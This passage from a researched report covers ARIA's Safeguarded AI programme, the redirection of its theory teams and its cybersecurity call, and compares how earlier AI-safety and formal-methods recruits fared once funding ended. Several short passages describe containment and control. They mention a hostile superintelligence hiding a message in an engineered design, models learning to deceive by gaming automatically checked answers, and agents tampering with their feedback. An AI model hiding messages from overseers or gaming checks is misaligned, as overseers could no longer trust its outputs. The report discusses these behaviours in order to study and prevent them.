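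That spring Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann, who had worked on it since before it began, and became its technical adviser. ARIA's directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and Dalrymple had served almost three. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes the agency's programmes as "designed to outlive their founders".

Ammann's May 2026 plan made societal resilience the main goal, as an international consensus on gatekeepers looked less likely. The first step was to take software that many people depend on and make it much harder to attack.

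In August, ARIA folded Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that had contained the programme, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA added a note to Dalrymple (2023), the document that defined the old area, saying that the area's remit continues in full and that no active funding changed. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes the new area's purpose as helping "humans and machines thrive together". The move may make little practical difference, but mathematicians could see from the old name that ARIA wanted them.

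### Cut off, but still funded

On 20 November 2025, Baez reported on his blog Azimuth that "all but a few teams" had been cut off from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. The remaining project had three parts. Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would probably build a "categorical core", software for programming with ideas from category theory. Myers would develop his double operadic theory. Others would build example applications.

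This made it much easier for Myers to integrate the teams' formalisms, because ten formalisms make 45 pairs that may have to fit together and three make only three. But a team outside the smaller project could no longer count on anyone using its formalism.

The table compares Baez's account with ARIA's list of the 22 theory projects, as it stood in August 2026.

| | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
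| Baez named a lead as part of the smaller project | 3 | 1 |
| Baez did not name a lead | 12 | 6 |

Baez apologised for leaving people out, so some of the 12 active projects in the bottom row may belong in the top one. A team could be cut off and still be active, because ARIA can stop planning to use its results and still honour its contract. When Ammann took over, months after the cuts Baez described, ARIA said the handover would not change the contracts, funding or objectives of its tooling Creators.

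"Closed" may mean only that a contract ended on time. The first round of theory funding was due to run until September 2025, and a team that didn't seek or win more money would have finished then. Jade Master's project is closed, for instance, yet Baez expected her to build a tool for coloured Petri nets, one of the example applications.

The closures show no clear pattern by type of recruit. Kosoy's project, the only one whose lead clearly came from alignment, is closed. All four projects whose leads had already worked on verifying learning systems are active. However, if ARIA had picked seven of the 22 projects to close at random, all four would have stayed open about 19% of the time.

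A theorist with a contract and no obligation to the main project is comfortable, but has less reason to keep working on ARIA's problem. Once a team was no longer helping to build the common modelling language, it had to find another use for its results in AI safety or go back to mathematics for its own sake. The papers these teams publish over the next two years should show which they chose.

### Where the recruits are now

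ARIA's list does not include the reasons for the closures or what the seven teams did next. Three of the leads had other ties to the field. Nobuko Yoshida also co-led one of the application projects at the University of Oxford, Master had the Petri net work, and Kosoy had her own long-standing alignment research programme. It is unclear whether Ohad Kammar, Fabio Zanasi, Alexandra Silva and Stefano Gogioso still work on AI safety, or who funds that work if they do. Kammar, Zanasi and Silva had university posts when ARIA funded them, so they could return to their earlier research without looking for a new job.

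More is known about the people who stayed in the main project. Capucci and Myers published their paper on Lyapunov functions in April 2026, and a month later Ammann included it in the reading list for ARIA's new plan. Both were also supposed to write the programme's main theoretical text with Sophie Libkind, Jason Brown and others. It was due in September 2026, but ARIA's programme page did not list it among the updates in October, though it may have appeared elsewhere. The text matters to people outside the programme because it is supposed to explain how the whole theory works, which is hard to learn from 22 teams' separate papers.

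Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on formal verification and machine learning, moved from a research post at Oxford to ARIA, where he is now the programme's science and technology lead. He also helps run a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. He has made a career in AI safety, but nothing on ARIA's page connects his move to the agency's theory grants.

ARIA still funds or employs most of the people whose current work is easy to trace. Their cases can show that recruits will stay while the funding lasts, but not what recruits would do without it.

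### What Dalrymple thinks of the original plan

Dalrymple still believes the original plan could work as engineering. In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he described keeping a superintelligent AI in a secure container and giving it only problems with one correct answer. Suppose people ask it for a protective mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs might qualify, and a hostile system could choose one with a hidden message engraved on it. People would therefore add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest surface and then the most uniform curvature, until the AI could prove that only one design was best. The AI could then only hand over that design or refuse.

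This is a good answer to the worry that an untrusted system will pick whichever acceptable design suits it. But people have to write all the tiebreakers, and Dalrymple estimates that they could do so only for tasks that generate about 5% to 12% of GDP. They also have to describe the problem correctly, because tiebreakers that narrow the choice to a single design don't help if the description is of the wrong mask.

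Dalrymple no longer thinks the plan can work politically. It needed every organisation with enough computing power to adopt safe methods of this kind. He cited a Reuters report from late 2025 that China had a huge project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that if China's leaders think the project might succeed, they have little reason to agree to slow down. He also thought that companies and governments did not consider the risk high enough to give up the race. In 2022 he predicted that the research would take five to ten years, and he now thinks even five would be too long.

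Dalrymple has also become much less worried about alignment itself. In *Dialogue*, from January 2026, he and Gabriel Alfour debated the claim that leading language models had learned what it means to be good, and were not just mirroring human values. Alfour sharply disagreed with it. By July, Dalrymple put the chance of an AI catastrophe at less than 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022. His evidence comes largely from long conversations with models. He admits that it is too personal to pass on, so it gives other researchers little reason to change their plans.

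Dalrymple now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against rogue systems. They would store and check their proofs in Kolm, a new database that can exchange results with Lean. In about two years, the purpose of the theorists' mathematics has gone from helping contain dangerous AI to helping protect software from attack and now, in Dalrymple's view, to helping good AI systems trust each other.

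His advice to AI companies has changed quickly too. In November 2025 he hoped they would train models on tasks from ARIA's toolkit, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. By July 2026 he was urging them not to use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, because he thought models learned to deceive when they gamed the checks. A reliable proof checker might avoid that problem, but the change could reasonably confuse a theorist trying to follow the programme's reasoning.

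### The cybersecurity call

Ammann explained the new direction in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, she argued, but defenders also have to install each fix on systems that may be old or impossible to switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The obstacle has been the labor required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years, but AI could make verification much faster.

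ARIA opened a £20 million call on 20 May 2026. It wanted three to six "blue teams", with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build important software and prove it secure. One independent "red team" would try to break it. The work runs in eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, the blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch.
2. In the seventh week, the red team attacks the component and reports what it tried.
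3. In the eighth week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's examples is SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A blue team might start with the code that reads incoming packets, go on to the login procedure and eventually build a complete replacement. The specification would have to cover any sequence of bytes a stranger could send. If the proof is valid but the blue team has forgotten a possible attack, the red team may find it.

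Proofs about software cannot prevent every cyberattack. ARIA estimates that attacks on code and hardware alone account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Most of the rest involves other methods, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password.

The call suits verification engineers who know security and already use AI heavily. ARIA expects a typical team to have only two to four people, with up to £200,000 per sprint for computing. That is about as much as an average theory project received in total. Over seven sprints, a team could spend £1.4 million on computing, or about half of a typical award. An experienced engineer can direct many AI agents with that money, but a newcomer would have to learn the subject while meeting a deadline every eight weeks.

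Category theorists have little to apply for. ARIA had allocated all its tooling money by May, and the cybersecurity call excludes work that doesn't aim to go beyond a research prototype, as well as tools that come without a finished security component. Proof-assistant developers can still apply to verify a proof checker, because ARIA counts that as critical software. Researchers abroad may struggle to qualify, because the call normally requires more than half of the spending and working time to be in Britain, and three of the theory projects are at universities in Italy and Estonia.

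ARIA has since funded eight projects with a total of £22 million, according to ARIA's *Insights*. They range from containing AI agents, which is close to the original programme's aim, to protecting code on millions of Android devices, which would be worthwhile even if AI agents were perfectly aligned.

The call remains open to blue teams on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as the autumn deadline, with decisions due on 30 November. In December, ARIA had not yet announced dates for the next round. Under the original timetable, all projects end in November 2027, so a team that starts in January 2027 would have time for five full sprints, compared with seven or eight for a team that started in September 2026.

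### Good judgement or one director's plan

Cancelling the machine-learning award looks like the right decision. A year later, Google DeepMind verified Signal's cryptographic code using agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's general-purpose models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. A new non-profit with £18 million would have struggled to keep up. The theory ARIA had already paid for wasn't wasted either, since better AI makes a good specification language more useful.

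How ARIA made the decision is less reassuring for anyone thinking of changing fields. The teams that had spent months on their proposals lost their chance after one conversation and a call to the chief executive. Theorists who started in autumn 2024 had worked under Dalrymple for only about a year and a half when he stepped down. ARIA gives its directors short terms and wide powers so that they will drop projects that aren't working, and it openly says it redirects Creators when necessary. This is sensible when AI is changing so quickly, but a mathematician who leaves an established subject needs the new one to last longer than one director's plan.

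The change probably did most theorists little financial harm, since their contracts continued or may have ended on time. Losing the people who were waiting to use their work hurt many of them more. Theorists who had joined mainly to do category theory might not mind, and might even enjoy the freedom, but those who had joined to make AI safer would have more reason to leave. A safety funder should most want to keep this second group. It could reduce the risk of losing them by connecting each theorist with a second group that needs the results, preferably one outside the programme.

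### ARIA's plans for after 2027

Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, when Dalrymple expects its first useful tools. ARIA hopes that researchers, start-ups and AI companies will keep developing them as open-source software. In May 2026 it was still working out how to maintain them, and was considering another call for applications in 2027. The blue teams can get help finding customers or starting companies, and ARIA may give extra money to those close to deploying their software.

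ARIA's plan includes no funding for the theorists after the programme ends. The new research area could include future programmes in mathematics for safe AI, but ARIA has not promised one.

Even if ARIA succeeds completely, it might create few jobs for category theorists. ARIA compares its highest ambition to the relational model, a mathematical theory of databases that Edgar Codd published in 1970 and that led to the language SQL. Millions of people have used SQL without studying the theory behind it. If ARIA's tools succeed in the same way, engineers and AI agents will use them every day, and most of the theorists will need something else to work on.

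## What became of earlier recruits when their funding ended

ARIA is still funding most of its theorists, so nobody yet knows what they will do without its money. But MIRI's workshops in the 2010s and a round of grants in 2015 also recruited mathematicians and verification specialists into AI safety. Programmes in formal methods, cancer research and the microbiology of buildings offer further comparisons.

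### MIRI's workshops

MIRI invited outsiders to work on its problems for a weekend to three weeks. In 2013, 32 people besides Yudkowsky took part, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*. They came from places such as Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton and Google, and none worked for MIRI. The workshops probably cost little more than travel and accommodation.

Much of the work that year was about an AI that wants to build an improved version of itself. It should first prove that its successor will be safe. If the successor acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, the builder needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Let □φ mean that a logical system T has a proof of the statement φ. The builder wants T to prove

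□φ → φ

for every φ. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that whenever T proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ itself. A system that trusted its own proofs this much would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones, and its guarantees would be worthless.

A partial solution uses a series of systems in which T₁₀₀ trusts the proofs of T₉₉, T₉₉ trusts those of T₉₈, and so on. Each successor has to reason in a weaker system than its builder, and the series ends after 100 generations. Benja Fallenstein, then at the University of Bristol, found a series that never ends, in which each system proves the next one consistent. One of the seven short reports from the December workshop in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) covers this result. A logician could start on a problem like this without knowing any machine learning, and AISI now wants the same to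 be true of its well-posed problems.

Five of the 32 people, including Fallenstein, later joined MIRI's staff, as did at least three people from later workshops. Several stayed in the field for about a decade. Abram Demski came in 2013 from the University of Southern California and was still doing this research in 2024. Andrew Critch, who also came in 2013, co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026. Vanessa Kosoy attended in 2015, nine years before ARIA began funding theorists.

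John Baez also attended, in December 2013, and wrote two blog posts about it. Twelve years later he explained why he would not join ARIA's programme, so the week he spent on the problem had evidently not recruited him.

These careers are encouraging, but people who accept an invitation to spend a week on the logic of self-improving AI are probably already interested. It is also easier to identify the people who kept coming from MIRI's lists than to find out what happened to the rest.

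MIRI eventually gave up on the work. Its executive director, Nate Soares, who was recruited through the 2013 workshops, wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", according to a later MIRI strategy update. MIRI kept supporting its Agent Foundations team on a smaller scale, then turned to persuading policymakers and the public to stop the development of frontier AI. The team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers, according to MIRI's newsletter. It included Scott Garrabrant, who had come to a workshop from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2015.

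In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted that August, Demski (abramdemski, 2024) said he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. MIRI's decision, grant applications and job hunting had taken up much of his research time that year, but he was going back to the research anyway. So some recruits do carry on when the salary stops, at least for a while, though they lose months of work. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee said that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That is a colleague's opinion, but it suggests that people may also have kept using the ideas after the jobs ended.

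### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit then based in Boston, ran the first large competition for AI safety grants. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that nearly 300 people applied and that 37 teams were to share about $7 million over up to three years. Most of the projects concerned machine learning, ethics or policy, but four relied mainly on verification or logic. The amounts below come from FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

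| Lead | Institution | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Aiken | Stanford | $100,813 | Software for reasoning with probabilities, with proofs that it is correct |
| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | $36,750 | A toy agent that can trust a modified version of itself |
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Easier verification of AI that controls cars, aircraft and robots |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 | Toy models and formal foundations for alignment |

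Together they received $587,563, or about 8% of the total.

Kumar had attended MIRI's Oxford workshop in November 2013, and his project implemented its logic in software. His agent was to operate in Botworld, a simulated world whose robots can build, inspect and reprogram one another. An untrusted program, the suggester, proposes an action and a proof that the action is no worse than a default. A small, trusted program checks the proof and uses the default if the proof fails. ARIA's gatekeeper later divided the work in much the same way.

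Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, reported that they had released code and proved part of the design correct. Finishing it looked possible but would take about four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already put into the underlying tools. One difficulty was that the suggester's proof had to include an internal copy of Botworld, and their software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. A $36,750 grant could not have paid for all this work. They also concluded that proofs about AI were "premature" because it was still unclear what the specifications should be.

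Kumar stayed close to the subject. By 2017 he was working at Data61, part of Australia's national research agency, CSIRO. In 2020 he was the first author of REALab, a DeepMind paper about AI agents that tamper with the feedback they learn from. In July 2026 he found one of the two serious bugs in Lean's kernel.

Platzer's work was already closer to AI safety, as his theorem prover, KeYmaera, had helped to check a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists major contributions to KeYmaera X among the grant's results, along with a paper by Nathan Fulton and Platzer on proof certificates that others can check independently. The grant seems to have helped an existing research group extend a tool it would have kept developing anyway.

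Aiken's team planned to write several standard algorithms for calculating probabilities, prove each one correct and build a library of the mathematics they needed. FLI's selection of 43 early publications includes nothing by Aiken, but this does not show that the project failed. Most of those papers appeared within about a year of the start, and a library of formal proofs can take longer than that.

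MIRI's grant paid for more of its existing work. FLI's list includes Garrabrant's work on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant was still working on the foundations of alignment nine years after the grant began.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's competition and reviewed it after a year and a half. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others were projects it might have funded itself, and it thought they were unlikely to have happened without the competition. But eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling, long before ARIA asked its applicants what they would do without a grant. The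 reviewer, Daniel Dewey, had helped run the competition and said he had low confidence in these judgements.

Many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected to pay for one graduate student. A professor can write a few papers on AI safety with that much, but can't easily train a student who will make a career of it. FLI also had to issue its three-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and to get their universities to approve new staff.

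The published reviews stop well before 2020, so they cannot show whether Aiken or Platzer was still working on AI safety five or ten years later. The later careers of Kumar and Garrabrant are only two cases, too few to estimate how often recruits stayed in the field. Kumar and Garrabrant had both attended MIRI's workshops before their grants began, so the money supported people who had already shown an interest.

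### HACMS and the seL4 team

The history of the team that built the verified microkernel seL4 is very useful for understanding how specialists survive the loss of their main funder. It is of little use for judging whether recruits stay in a new field, because the team never changed fields.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) gave the team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, its most important test. The team's joint project with Boeing, Rockwell Collins, Galois and the University of Minnesota had US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. DARPA tried the software first on a small quadcopter and then on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, DARPA's testers had six weeks with the aircraft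 and more access to its computers than a real attacker could expect, but they could not disrupt it.

Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the engineers rewrote the code that mattered for security and used seL4 to isolate the old software in its own partitions. They did not have to prove everything on board correct. Fisher compares this to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes. The approach gives manufacturers a reason to adopt formal methods without starting again. DARPA reports that parts of the US government, defence companies and commercial firms have since taken up the tools. The team went on to a second DARPA project, CASE.

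By then the team belonged to CSIRO, which had absorbed NICTA into Data61 in 2015. In April 2020 the developers created the seL4 Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, to host the software independently of any single employer. CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* lists the founding members as Data61, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and four companies interested in using seL4.

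CSIRO disbanded the team 13 months later. It told the press that formal methods were a mature technology, now "well supported outside the organisation". The team's leader, Gernot Heiser, disputed this on his blog. His post *Dishonest and contradictory* (microkerneldude, 2021) also reports that CSIRO wanted to leave areas without enough market demand, which is hard to reconcile with strong outside support. According to InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*, CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave another reason at a Senate hearing, saying that CSIRO did not believe the team could develop an Australian company around the technology.

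The team's success with outsiders may therefore have made its funding easier to cut. A funder that wants its recruits to become independent will see a foundation and paying users as a sign that it can stop paying, perhaps before the team is ready.

Less than two weeks later, UNSW offered six months of funding, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. Heiser already had a chair there, and the university took over the team's outstanding contracts. In August, DARPA invited hackers at DEF CON to attack the HACMS quadcopter, and seL4 withstood their attacks, as Gernot Heiser (2021) told seL4 users. By the end of November, the group had a research agreement with Neutrality, a Swiss company that wanted to protect humanitarian organisations from cyberattacks. The Australian Research Council had also paid for part of the team's work on a version of seL4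 for RISC-V processors.

Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Foundation*, counted what had happened to the people.

| Date | Team members | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 38 | CSIRO 34, UNSW 4 |
| January 2021 | 26 | CSIRO 21, UNSW 5 |
| January 2022 | 22 | UNSW 22 |

The team shrank most before CSIRO disbanded it. By January 2022, 13 people had stayed and ten had moved elsewhere in the seL4 community, so 23 of 33 earlier members (70%) were still working with seL4 in some way. The other ten had left the project, and nine new people had joined. The 33 must include some who left before 2021, because the team had only 26 members by then.

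Heiser had a reason to present the upheaval as a success, and his figures cover only the first eight months after the cut, but his simple counts are more informative than anything FLI or MIRI published about its recruits. Heiser also thought that CSIRO's decision had helped to spread expertise, because developers who lost their jobs took what they knew to other organisations, although a funder interested only in its own team would have counted those ten people as losses.

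### The cancer centres

The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) ran a much larger recruitment effort. In 2009 it set up 12 Physical Sciences-Oncology Centers, where physicists, mathematicians, chemists and engineers worked with cancer biologists. In a second phase, which began in 2015, a centre at Northwestern University near Chicago received $9.6 million over five years, and a local research consortium added $1.5 million for instruments (Northwestern University, *How does a normal cell become a cancer cell*, 2015). That is more than 20 times as much as ARIA's average theory project received.

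Basner, Theisz and colleagues explain in *Measuring the evolution and output of cross-disciplinary collaborations* that the NCI planned its evaluation in advance. They developed ways to follow collaborations between disciplines while the programme was running. ARIA had a similar plan to survey its Creators twice a year. Such data are hard to reconstruct later.

But the National Cancer Institute (NCI) kept offering money, so the centres cannot show what physicists do when it ends. *PAR-22-147*, a later NCI call for proposals, still invited physical scientists to join teams studying cancer. A physicist in the network who lost one grant could apply for another on the same subject. ARIA has not promised further funding to category theorists leaving Safeguarded AI, so the comparison below excludes the centres. The NCI's continued funding does suggest that it thought one five-year phase was too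 short to establish a field, even with far more money than ARIA had for theory.

### The microbiology of buildings

In 2004 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, decided to create a new field, the study of microbes that live in buildings. It closed the programme about 15 years later. Because it planned to leave, it could use its last grants to prepare people for the end of its funding. In 2017 it gave the University of Oregon a final $1 million for a research centre the foundation had helped to found in 2010, partly so that the centre could find a lasting way to pay for itself (Sloan Foundation, 2017). It also renewed its support for microBEnet, the field's community website, one last time. microBEnet's *Network analysis of the Sloan-funded MoBE program publications* (2019) describes the programme as having "pretty much wrapped up".

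Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding*, tested whether Sloan had created a community or had just paid for a lot of papers. They used 307 works that the programme had funded up to the end of 2017 to draw a network linking researchers who had written together. For comparison, they used 698 authors outside the programme who had published in the same journals over the same period.

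They measured, among other things, how many separate clusters the network had, how many steps it took to cross it, and its density, the share of all possible links that exist. Suppose 20 researchers belong to four groups of five, and each has written papers with everyone in their own group but nobody outside it. The network has four clusters and a density of 40/190, or 21%. Three joint papers, each by one person from one group and one from the next, would turn the four clusters into one. The density would rise only to 23%, and crossing the network could still take seven steps. Researchers need to look at several measures because a few well-placed papers can make a field look united when most of its members have never worked together.

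Hicks and colleagues found that Sloan's researchers had formed a more consolidated community than the comparison group. The comparison is useful because almost any network of authors becomes more connected as papers accumulate. But some difference was likely, because Sloan was paying people to work together, and authors who only share a journal have little reason to. Two of the four people who did the study also worked on microBEnet, which depended on Sloan's money.

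The data stop in 2017, when Sloan was still making grants, which is a bigger limitation for judging whether the community lasted. The study shows that a funder can bring a community together in 13 years. Repeating it with papers from the 2020s could show whether the links survived. ARIA could use the same method on its theorists, starting with the papers they wrote before 2024.

### What went with survival

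The table compares the four groups that had to manage without a funder or prepare to do so.

| | MIRI's theorists | FLI's verification projects | The seL4 team | Sloan's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure posts | None once MIRI closed the team | University posts for some leads | A few at UNSW, which then took in the rest | A university centre still seeking lasting finance in 2017 |
| Shared tools | Mostly papers | KeYmaera X | seL4 and its proofs | A community website |
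| Second funder | Demski had found none after a month | Open Philanthropy, for one round | UNSW, the research council and a company | Still looking in 2017 |
| Outside users | Other alignment researchers | Aircraft safety, before the grant | Governments and industry | Not measured |
| What was left | Several people working independently | Software, and Kumar in AI safety | The software, and 23 of 33 people | A closer network, measured before the money stopped |

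The seL4 team had the most outside support, and its survival is the best documented. Its users had their own reasons to keep the software maintained, its leader had a university post, and its foundation had existed for 13 months when CSIRO left. In May 2026, ARIA was still working out how to maintain its open-source tools. It would have needed a similar body by about October 2026 to have the same lead time.

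Outside users also influence what the specialists work on, so a team that stays together because its tools are useful may still leave alignment. Neutrality wanted secure communications, so it paid the seL4 team to develop them. If power companies and security firms sustain ARIA's tools, they will pay for better models of power grids and safer software, and a theorist who joined because of the risks from advanced AI may end up working on neither.

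MIRI's recruits had almost none of these advantages, yet they are the clearest examples of people staying with alignment itself. The most likely explanation is that they cared about the problem. A funder that selects for motivation, as ARIA tried to, also has to pay people for long enough that their motivation isn't wasted, as happened on a small scale with Demski's lost months.

Students are harder to compare, because none of the programmes published a count of those who stayed. The best example comes from FLI's largest project grant, $342,727 to Stuart Russell at Berkeley. In spring 2016 Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI". By July 2018 a Berkeley centre of the same name had research interns, who spent a weekend working with MIRI's interns on open problems in AI safety. Russell was still in the field in 2024, when he co-wrote the paper on guaranteed-safe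 AI. He was not a typical recruit, because he was an established AI researcher with a permanent post and was already worried about AI safety. But a professor who stays can keep bringing in students for decades, which is usually impossible for a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends.

Holding meetings does not distinguish the groups that lasted from those that did not. FLI's grantees organised or took part in 87 workshops within 18 months, MIRI held workshops for years, and Sloan paid for a website where its researchers could find one another. Such activities are easy to arrange while there is money. A journal might last longer because its editors and authors have other employers, but none of these programmes seems to have depended on a journal.

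Four cases cannot show which of these features caused anything to survive. Good work attracts users, funders and job offers at the same time, so seL4 might have lasted even without a foundation because it was the best kernel of its kind. The choice of cases also favours survivors, because a team that breaks up completely rarely leaves a website or a talk by its leader about where everyone went. A fairer test would be to list every programme of this kind that ended in a given period, record what each one had a year before the end, and only then find out what its people were doing five years later.
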